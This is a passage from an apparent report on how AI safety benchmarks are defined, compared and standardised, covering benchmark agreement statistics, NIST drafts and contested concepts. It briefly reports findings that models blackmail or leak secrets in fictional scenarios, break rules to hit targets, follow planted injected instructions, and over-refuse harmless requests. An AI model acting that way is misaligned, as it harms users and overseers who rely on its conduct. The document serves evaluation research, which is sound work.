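The last row means that 24 of the 40 benchmarks could give top marks to an agent that refuses everything.

Li and colleagues then obtained scores for twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both plant instructions in material that the agent reads, much like the leak test on Heron's office assistant. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. These are five of the twelve models, and higher scores are less safe:

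| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the twelve on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

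To measure overall agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three tests rank four models from safest (1) to least safe (4):

| Model | Misuse test | Injection test | Leak test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Egret | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Plover | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Teal | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

If the tests agree, some models collect low totals and others high ones. If they don't, the totals bunch together around their average, here 7.5. With *m* tests, *n* models and *S* the sum of the squared distances from that average,

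*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

In this example *S* is 12.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 12.25 = 29, so W is 348 / 540, or 0.64. If all three tests had given the same order, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and W would have been 1.

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a *p*-value of 0.94 for the eleven models with scores on all four benchmarks. Random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

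### What the lack of agreement means

Li and colleagues describe the four rankings as "essentially unrelated", but a W of 0.10 can't establish that. Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25, and a lower value means that some of the tests tend to disagree. If two tests rank models in exactly opposite orders, W is 0, even though either ranking perfectly predicts the other. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench tended to rank models in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.53, but this was no longer significant after Li and colleagues corrected for comparing six pairs of benchmarks.

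The test was also fairly weak. With four benchmarks and eleven models, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing, because ten of the eleven models scored zero and Grok 4.20 failed one case out of 50. With so many tied scores, W is sensitive to how ties are handled. The rounded scores in the published table give a W of about 0.19 after the standard correction for ties, which is still no sign of agreement.

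Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have an attack success rate of 1.00 on AgentDojo and 0.00 on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test planted instructions. Li and colleagues explain the 1.00 by saying that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this doesn't explain the 0.00 on InjecAgent. The AgentDojo scale may instead be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the rate as one minus a "security" score, which would be a mistake if that score already counted successful attacks. They note that most of AgentDojo's separate workspaces rank the models similarly, but the rankings would still agree if the scale were reversed in every workspace.

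Reversing the column's scale raises W to about 0.56, which would be significant agreement. The study's main result therefore depends on the direction of one metric, which the `lower_is_better` field in Every Eval Ever records, though this doesn't show that the original scale is wrong.

These four benchmarks test different risks, so disagreement between them would not discredit any of them, even if the published figures are right. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests from its user may still follow instructions embedded in a web page. Safety may have several dimensions, as Li and colleagues suggest. Disagreement between two tests of the same property would be more worrying. AgentDojo and InjecAgent were the only such pair, and InjecAgent's scores of zero made that comparison uninformative.

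Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with 18 models released in 2024 and 2025 and three benchmarks, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, which also ranked the models differently. In an early result with seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to rank them in opposing orders, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (where −1 means opposite orders and 1 means the same order). With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Small samples can easily mislead, since a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

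Agreement was most expected between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, since both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. After adjustment for general knowledge, their scores had a correlation of 0.72, but the interval around that figure runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, had the safest score on AgentHarm, and part of that score may reflect failed attempts.

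### Do tests with the same label agree?

The largest check of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. Desai, Truong and colleagues labelled each benchmark, for example as "refusal" or "bias", by the purpose stated in the benchmark's own paper, then tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models alike. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar or the answer format distorted the results.

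Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative. Benchmarks of general ability mostly correlated so strongly that "reasoning" and "knowledge" were hard to tell apart.

Agreement between benchmarks sometimes depended more on how they scored answers than on what they were supposed to measure. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format (such as multiple choice, or free text graded by a language model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-text tests of refusal. A benchmark's scores for gender bias resembled its own scores for racial bias more than they resembled another benchmark's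 scores for gender bias.

BBQ, the stereotype test used as an example for benchmark cards, may be partly mislabelled. When a passage gives no clue to the answer, a model may pick the stereotyped one because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score had an average correlation with reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias tests. For recent commercial models, this score is often the only bias result that companies report. BBQ's card correctly lists accuracy as one of its metrics, but more detail on the card would not have revealed the problem, and Desai and colleagues needed results from dozens of models to find it.

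Some labels passed, including refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The two had a strong inverse relation, as their designers intended, with models that are good at refusing harmful requests tending to refuse more harmless ones too.

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof of bad tests. A concept can have parts that don't rise and fall together. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs that need not correlate, and doctors still find the total useful. "Bias" may also have such parts. If so, a single label hides which part a benchmark measures, and a search for all results on bias would return scores that should not be averaged.

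### Safetywashing

A safety label can also be applied to a test that measures general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. If any larger model scores better on a company's safety test, a better score is poor evidence that the company has done anything about safety.

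Later results are more mixed. Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA-Diamond and compared it with two safety outcomes:

| Outcome | Correlation with knowledge, 21 models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Both correlations rose when newer models were added, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Desai and colleagues also found that more capable models did better on some safety tests and worse on others, with the worse results on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

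Safety scores can correlate negatively with capability because, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, a strong model may be able to help design a weapon when a weak one can't. A test with a positive correlation can still be useful, since a model often has to understand a request to see that it is harmful. The 2024 warning applies to particular benchmarks, not to safety tests in general, which is a good reason to record the correlation for each test. Li and colleagues include it in their proposed minimum standard for reports.

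### What designers say about their own tests

Labels would be more reliable if designers defined what they meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Its 29 expert reviewers used the same list of questions about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

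| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Among those definitions, the concept is contested | 47.8% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| It compares the benchmark with others for a similar property | 35.2% |
| It uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Only about 41% of the papers offer a widely agreed definition (the product of the first two rows). The rest either define something contested or give no definition. Even a careful benchmark card for one of those papers could only repeat the contested definition or report that there is none.

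These figures describe language model benchmarks in general, because only about 8% of the papers were about alignment. The figures for alignment may be worse, since Bean and colleagues single it out as a field whose benchmarks often target contested ideas such as harmlessness. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. For most papers, only one expert made the main judgements. On a sample of 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

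### What a record can settle

Metadata can show that two results are not comparable much more easily than it can show that they are. For example, Heron's developer reported a leak rate of 0.12 for it, while Rowan Lab reported 0.31. If the records list different judges, or three attempts per scenario in one and a single attempt in the other, a reader knows not to compare the scores directly. If every field matches, the reader has ruled out only the causes of the gap that the schema covers. The judge may still make more mistakes on one set of answers, and the two sets of scenarios may still test different weaknesses.

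To find out whether two tests with the same label measure the same thing, someone would have to run both on a few dozen models, check that the rankings agree, and check that they agree less with rankings from tests of something else, such as reasoning. Doing this from scratch takes a lot of computing time; Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors. They argue that a shared, standardised collection of results for each test item would make it feasible to run such checks routinely, and they name the EvalEval Coalition's database as a step towards one. The database can store the evidence needed to check whether the labels mean the same thing, but it can't establish this by itself.

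Raw scores would not be interchangeable just because both tests ranked the models in the same order. Rowan Lab's scenarios might be harder than the developer's, so that a score of 0.31 on one test is equivalent to 0.12 on the other. An analyst could work out the conversion only from models that were run on both tests.

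## Definitions set by governments and standards bodies

Governments and standards bodies can sometimes make others use a benchmark label in the same way, because their definitions may end up in contracts and laws. Researchers lack that power, though they can find out whether two benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of the work of setting definitions. NIST says one aim of AI standards is to help people "converge on foundational concepts and terminology" so that their technical approaches and evaluation methods work together.

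By December 2026, governments had defined many basic terms of AI evaluation, but mostly in drafts and voluntary guidance, and the definitions did not all match.

### How a term gains force

A term usually starts in research. For a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning systems, NIST staff reviewed the literature, talked to specialists and kept their terms consistent with published research (NIST, 2026). They hope that other standards will draw on the vocabulary.

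What an evaluator risks by ignoring a term depends on who has adopted it. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmark papers for construct validity, can only persuade evaluators. Government guidance adds official backing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cites their review and advises evaluators to check that a test measures the intended construct. An evaluator can ignore this advice without breaking any rule, but a client may ask why.

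A voluntary standard has more force, because an organisation that claims to conform must do everything the standard requires, and a buyer can make conformity a condition of a contract. Experts negotiate these standards by consensus in bodies such as ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

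The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal duty. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it does not define what makes an evaluation sound. The European Commission published the final version of a more detailed General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. As the Network points out, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. As adopted, the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026.

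In ordinary scientific use, a result has internal validity if it reflects what the test was supposed to vary rather than a fault in the procedure. Counting Heron's failed connections as harmful answers would be such a fault. A result has external validity if it carries over to real conditions.

Appendix 3 does not list construct validity by name. The second laboratory's test of Heron, which uses mostly harmless requests, could do well on all three criteria and still be poor evidence about misuse. The procedure may be sound, another team could repeat it, and Heron may refuse harmless requests just as often in real use. An assessor who objected would have to treat measuring the wrong construct as a failure of internal or external validity.

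The Code also used these terms before the other official documents explained them. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks came six months after the Code, and the Network's guidance came a year after it. A planned international standard on AI testing was still an outline in July 2026. Companies that signed the Code in 2025 therefore promised to demonstrate external validity before any of this guidance on how to do so existed.

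### NIST's drafts

| Draft | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Draft of January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| Zero draft on testing | Basic terms and a general framework | An outline from 2025, with no full draft by the end of July |
| Zero draft on documentation | Public documents about models and datasets | Full draft of July 2026; comments closed on 16 September |
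| NIST AI 200-2 | The "TEVV-Athlon" framework | Draft of August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Tests of how much AI helps people do a task | Draft of 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February |

The draft NIST AI 800-2 is for technical staff who run benchmarks. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results, and it ends with a glossary. In its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST calls adoption voluntary and asks readers which other terms the field should standardise. No final version appears to have followed, and the Network's July 2026 guidance still cites the January draft.

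A zero draft is a proposal detailed enough for a standards body to start from. NIST began the project in March 2025 because people had told it that AI standards took too long and needed a wider range of expertise. It collects comments on an outline, writes and revises a draft, and submits it to a standards body. NIST plans to send the testing draft through INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States, to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. Either could decline or rewrite it. NIST expects to have no more say over the final standard than any ordinary contributor, so the definitions in its outline are initial proposals.

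### Four words for checking a system

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) tries to distinguish testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which people often group together as "TEVV". The examples with Heron are from this report, not the NIST draft.

| Term | NIST's meaning, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets defined criteria | A company compares Heron's office assistant with a rival before buying |
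| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | The developer runs 50 leak scenarios and counts the leaks |
| Verification | Evaluation against a specification | The developer checks that the leak rate is below the 15% in its contract |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of an intended use | A law firm checks whether the assistant is safe with its clients' files |

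The assistant passes verification with a leak rate of 12%, but the law firm would probably still reject it. A record that said only "passed" would not show that difference. NIST's distinction would help if evaluators adopted it.

The definitions of verification and validation come from the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards, and the definition of testing draws on the ISO 17000 family, which concerns checks on whether products meet a standard. NIST modelled the outline's structure on ISO/IEC 42001, about managing AI in an organisation, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, about software testing. It wants its terms to stay as close as possible to existing ISO and IEC definitions, which include those in ISO/IEC 22989, a general AI vocabulary published in 2022. SC 42 has also been developing a separate series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119.

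Borrowed definitions keep AI terminology consistent with medicine, manufacturing and other fields where people already verify and validate things. But they assume that a system has a specification to verify it against and a known use to validate it for. A general-purpose chatbot has neither in full, because its developer can't list everything people will ask of it. NIST concedes part of this problem, stating that formal verification of large models is generally impossible and that evaluators may never be able to turn some requirements into testable criteria, particularly on heavily debated ethical questions.

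In machine learning, "test data" means inputs kept out of training, which has little to do with testing as a form of assessment. NIST considers this double meaning harmless as long as readers can tell which is meant. "Red teaming" is a worse case, because some of its uses in AI conflict with other uses in AI and with uses in other fields.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) is more cautious still. NIST limited its templates to fields that already had broad consensus and left most of the detail on how to fill them in to later work. It defined only the term "field", and only provisionally. Many people had asked for a template covering whole AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them, but NIST judged that researchers hadn't studied system documentation enough to standardise it. Heron's office assistant is a system in this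 sense. The template would have room for the model inside it but not for the email tool and system prompt, even though the leak rate partly depends on them.

In August 2026 NIST released a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduces a four-stage method for an organisation to design an assessment for its own needs. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST lists the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among the matters for comment. It had tried to define the same four terms a year before and evidently didn't regard the definitions as settled.

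The framework's flexibility makes evaluations harder to compare. If a bank and a hospital each design a TEVV-Athlon for Heron, both designs will use the terms "Event" and "Block" but may have no tasks or metrics in common.

NIST sometimes limits a definition to one document. In a report on its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) defines "application" as a generative AI system that NIST can reach through a programming interface to test it. Under that definition, a chatbot that NIST has no access to is not an application. NIST warns in the glossary that the definition applies only to that report. It works there, but would cause trouble if copied into a shared vocabulary.

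These drafts are all public, but the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 without disclosing the document, its metrics or its starting date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Outsiders can't adopt definitions they haven't seen, or tell whether a company's published score used them.

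### "Evaluation" in two official documents

NIST and the Network disagree about what kind of thing an evaluation is.

| | NIST's testing outline | The Network's best practice document |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation is | the act of determining whether something meets criteria | a set of tasks presented to a model |
| Can it consist of interviews with users? | Yes | No |
| Relation to testing | Testing is one way to evaluate | A "testing run" is a set of evaluations |

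Suppose Rowan Lab gives Heron two question sets, one on chemistry and one on law, and interviews 20 employees about its answers. NIST could call this one evaluation that combines two methods, testing and interviews. Under the Network's definitions, the two question sets are two evaluations that together make up one testing run, and the interviews are not an evaluation. The phrase "two independent evaluations" in a sales brochure would therefore be accurate only under the Network's definitions.

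The Network acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it says that others often call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity, and that it chose its own usage for simplicity. "Run" causes a similar problem. In Every Eval Ever, a run is one execution of one evaluation, so a single testing run in the Network's sense could produce several run records.

Elsewhere, the two bodies use different names for the same idea. The Network notes that what it calls "capability elicitation", the effort to bring out a model's full ability, is called "performance optimisation" in NIST AI 800-2. Usage also varies within the Network's document. Its terminology list defines "modularity" as an evaluation's compatibility with many models, but its advice on writing code uses "modular" for software built from interchangeable parts.

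### What the Network agreed on

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in late 2025, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed:

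- Evaluators should state their objectives in advance.
- They should report enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance, and test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
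- Evaluators should strengthen validity, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone would dispute any of these, which is probably why ten members could accept them. The members consider report templates an effective way to improve transparency, but participants could not agree on how flexible a template should be, because evaluations vary so much. STREAM takes a strict approach and Evaluation Cards a permissive one. Participants also left open how much detail evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities, and how to test whole systems and not just models.

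In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed the best practice document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. Its intended readers are third-party evaluators, organisations that test models made by others.

The most useful part for comparing scores is the distinction between how a model generates its outputs and how evaluators judge them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubric and graders. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. By this standard, the LLaMA 65B scores from EleutherAI's harness and HELM were not comparable because the two harnesses judged answers differently, which is a more serious problem than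 the small differences in their prompts.

The Network also advises evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best from a model to use separate questions for this and for the reported score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it says that the absolute number of questions matters more. On a benchmark of 200 questions, 40 to 60 would be left for the final score. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way with 40 questions, compared with 6 points with all 200. The advice could also introduce a new kind of mismatch, because two laboratories that split the benchmark differently would report scores on different questions under the same name. The Network asks evaluators to document the split.

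The Network also asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. These records would fill many of the gaps that the EvalEval Coalition found in public results. But the Network doesn't prescribe a file format or field names, so two evaluators could follow the advice and still produce records that software can't combine.

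### Most safety tests are out of scope

The document covers automated tests that already exist, and mainly tests of capability. The Network leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It also excludes six kinds of evaluation:

| Excluded | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Safeguard and red-team tests | Whether an adversary can get past a model's protections |
| Agentic evaluations | How an agent uses tools and handles long tasks |
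| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift studies | Whether AI makes people better at a task than, say, an internet search |
| Expert capability assessments | Whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Open-world evaluations | An emerging field of more open-ended tests |

Almost every safety test of Heron is on this list of exclusions. The leak test is agentic and adversarial. The refusal rate on harmful requests is also excluded, because the Network excludes refusal testing as a form of red-teaming, even when a program does the scoring. A test of whether a model would blackmail someone measures propensity. The Network does not exclude multiple-choice tests of general or hazardous knowledge, where evaluators already agree fairly well on what counts as a right answer.

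This was a sensible place to start, since new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and the Network says much of its advice also applies to agents, which it plans to focus on next. Until then, the official definitions are most developed for the tests where disagreement over terms does the least harm.

### What two commenters wanted changed

NIST invited comments on its testing outline until 12 September 2025. Two of the responses came from organisations with a direct interest in the result.

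The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members build the most advanced models, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models in an appendix that would extend the existing ISO and IEC standards without replacing them. It compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program may make mistakes, but requirements for it are fairly easy to write because its inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

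The Forum also asked NIST to define "model" and "system" separately, because a deployed system adds safeguards that change its behaviour. A score for Heron alone could differ greatly from one for Heron behind a filter. It also wanted NIST to separate the tests a developer runs while building a product from those an assessor runs to decide whether it conforms to a standard, because their aims differ even though their methods overlap.

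The Forum also argued that evaluators should often measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This would change what some risk scores mean. If 30% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with Heron and 28% complete it with a search engine, the marginal figure is two percentage points. A reader who confused that figure with the 30% completion rate would badly misjudge the model. Marginal risk is close to uplift, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), though nothing indicates that the Forum's letter prompted that draft.

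The Forum's points about models and systems are hard to dispute. Its request for separate guidance deserves more caution, because the Forum recommended that NIST base that guidance partly on the Forum's own technical reports. Companies would then have a large role in writing the terms others use to judge their products.

Hugging Face (2025) objected that NIST treated evaluation purely as TEVV, when it also includes benchmarking, exploratory tests, safety tests and studies of real-world effects. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because NIST's definition of evaluation already covers any documented method of judging a system against criteria, and NIST lists scoring answers on a fixed dataset as an example of testing. The objection is stronger for exploratory testing, because NIST's definition requires criteria, and people who probe a model for unexpected behaviour may have none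 until they find something.

Hugging Face asked NIST to be more specific about validity. It wanted the standard to include construct validity and test-retest reliability (whether repeating a test gives the same result), with accepted thresholds. It also wanted NIST to define two threats to validity: contamination, where test questions leak into training data, and saturation, where scores are too close to the maximum to separate models. These definitions would lead to criteria for retiring benchmarks that are no longer useful. Hugging Face also praised NIST for not prescribing methods in a fast-changing field, which is hard to reconcile with its request for thresholds, since an acceptable level of agreement between judges depends on the method and the task.

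Of the two, Hugging Face was also more concerned with records. It asked that results be readable by both people and machines, and that NIST build on model cards and dataset cards instead of starting a parallel system. Hugging Face would benefit because it hosts many of those cards, but evaluators would also avoid having to use another format.

Neither response can have had much visible effect yet, because the testing draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

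### A new name by executive order

A government can also change a term by executive order. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order covers new official documents, reports and websites. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. For now, SI includes everything that federal law already defines as AI, but the order starts work on a new statutory definition.

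Under this usage, a simple spam filter counts as super intelligence (SI). AI developers generally use the term for an intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the term's meaning was still causing confusion in December. NIST now describes its late-1960s work on automated fingerprint identification as an early SI evaluation.

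The change immediately affects anyone who catalogues evaluations. The same NIST centre released the draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January, as CAISI, and the draft on uplift in November, as CAISSI. A search for "AI" would find the January draft by its number but could miss the draft on uplift, which has "SI" in its title and is numbered NIST SP 2400-801. A crosswalk could fix this with one row that matches SI in federal documents to AI in other documents. The row would need a date, because the match may stop being exact if Congress adopts a new definition. Wiley warns that federal terms could also diverge from those in international standards, which NIST's zero drafts try to stay consistent with.

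## Whether formal definitions settle contested concepts too early

The executive order of September 2026 gave AI a new federal name in a day, but the name's legal meaning is still open. Names are fairly easy to change back. Critics of formal vocabularies worry more about meanings, and their objection has four steps:

1. People disagree about what "safety", "harm" and "deception" mean, partly because they hold different values.
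2. A formal vocabulary has to choose among the meanings.
3. Once people build tools, datasets and rules on that choice, changing it becomes expensive.
4. An early choice can therefore last even if it was careless or favoured one side.

There is strong evidence that people disagree about how to define contested concepts in AI safety evaluation. It is only partly true that a vocabulary must use a single definition for each one. How disruptive it is to change a definition depends largely on what people have built on it.

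### When more data won't settle a definition

Some disputes over terms end when researchers learn more, but *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes one that didn't, over whether COMPAS was fair. COMPAS is a program used in the American justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

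Both statements can be true of one program. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People scored high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk scores that prove right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly scored high risk | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk scores that prove right, and *s* the share of reoffenders the tool catches. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly scored high risk is then

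*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups and the tool makes some mistakes, *w* must differ whenever *p* does. More data could not show which figure measures fairness, so people have to decide which kind of error matters more. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. In their view, many arguments over formulas are really arguments over values, and the people whom the system affects are shut out because the arguments are conducted in mathematics.

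Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the point to AI safety. They think that whether a machine behaves intelligently doesn't depend on who is judging, but that people have to work out the criteria for "safe" by deliberation. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about Heron could still score it differently. If a nurse asks Heron what dose of a common painkiller is fatal, one evaluator might count an answer as harmful because a suicidal person could ask the same thing, while the other might count a refusal as harmful because the nurse needs to know.

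The best reply to this objection is that it doesn't apply to most of a run record. Nobody has a moral objection to someone else's definition of temperature or harness version. The objection applies mainly to constructs and hazard classes, and to metrics that depend on them, such as attack success rate, which depends on what counts as a successful attack. Having to choose a meaning also doesn't show that a concept is flawed. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even height requires choices, such as whether to include shoes, and that sitting height may be more useful for someone who uses a wheelchair.

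### Four levels between a concept and a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates deciding what a concept means from measuring it. It uses a four-level framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Its main example is a test of how much a chatbot's answers demean social groups.

| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to a term | Text that demeans any group, in any sense |
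| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | The number of times the text compares women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | Annotators, their written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts |
| Measurement | The result | For instance, 14 occurrences in 1,000 answers |

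People can disagree at the second level without knowing anything about software. A disabled person might object that the definition leaves out a common way of demeaning disabled people, calling them "inspirational". By contrast, a bug that leaves one of the patterns out of the total is a fault in the instrument, and a programmer can fix it without asking what "demeaning" means. Wallach and colleagues want designers to write the definition down separately so that users, policymakers and members of the affected groups can argue about it. Few of them could find the same choices in a scoring script.

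Designers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only general definitions of a stereotype. Their crowdworkers therefore had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts, and they may have decided differently. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have similar gaps. Someone has to choose whether the threshold for copying is 30 tokens or 50, and whether a translation counts. These choices change the score, which may matter in a copyright dispute.

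Evaluators can't keep a concept open by declining to define it, because any test that produces a score already depends on some meaning, and an unwritten definition is harder to challenge. This considerably weakens the objection that formal definitions settle contested concepts too early. However, a shared vocabulary binds more people to one definition. The designers of a benchmark define "harm" only for their own test, while a committee that defines it for a common database may do so for thousands of records.

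### Recording rival definitions

A vocabulary can avoid some of that by giving the definition a field of its own. Suppose Heron's developer and Rowan Lab both test it for deception:

| Field | Developer | Rowan Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Deception | Deception |
| Definition | D1, version 1: a statement that contradicts the model's own written reasoning | D2, version 1: an answer that leaves its reader with a false belief |
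| Instrument | A judge model compares each answer with the reasoning | Fifty readers take a quiz after reading the answers |
| Score | 0.04 | 0.22 |

A search for "deception" finds both results, and software can be set up not to average them because the definitions differ. Jacobs and Wallach note that researchers have long disagreed about whether a measurement is valid only if people agree on one understanding of the construct. In more permissive traditions, researchers need only state which understanding they are measuring. The table follows this approach, while a closed list with a single definition of deception would follow the stricter one.

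The permissive design still involves choices. Someone decided that D2 belongs under "deception", though a critic might call it a test of misleading errors. A website with room for only one figure needs a default, and most readers will never see the other figure. If anyone can add a definition, there may soon be as many definitions as laboratories, much like contributors' free-text entries in `additional_details`.

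Conflicting definitions need more care in an ontology than in a plain schema. If one laboratory specifies that deception requires intent and another specifies that it doesn't, software that loads both rules as facts about a single class may reach a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Designers can prevent this by giving each definition its own class under a loosely defined parent class, which supports searching but very little automatic reasoning.

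### What makes a definition hard to change

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) studies classification systems in medicine, nursing and government. Bowker and Star write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they call it dangerous, partly because people stop noticing categories once everyday work depends on them.

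One of Bowker and Star's examples is how the US government records race. In October 1997 it decided to let people choose more than one racial category, a change they expected to cost at least several million dollars. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option with good reason, because they depended on the old data and feared losing distinctions that policy relied on.

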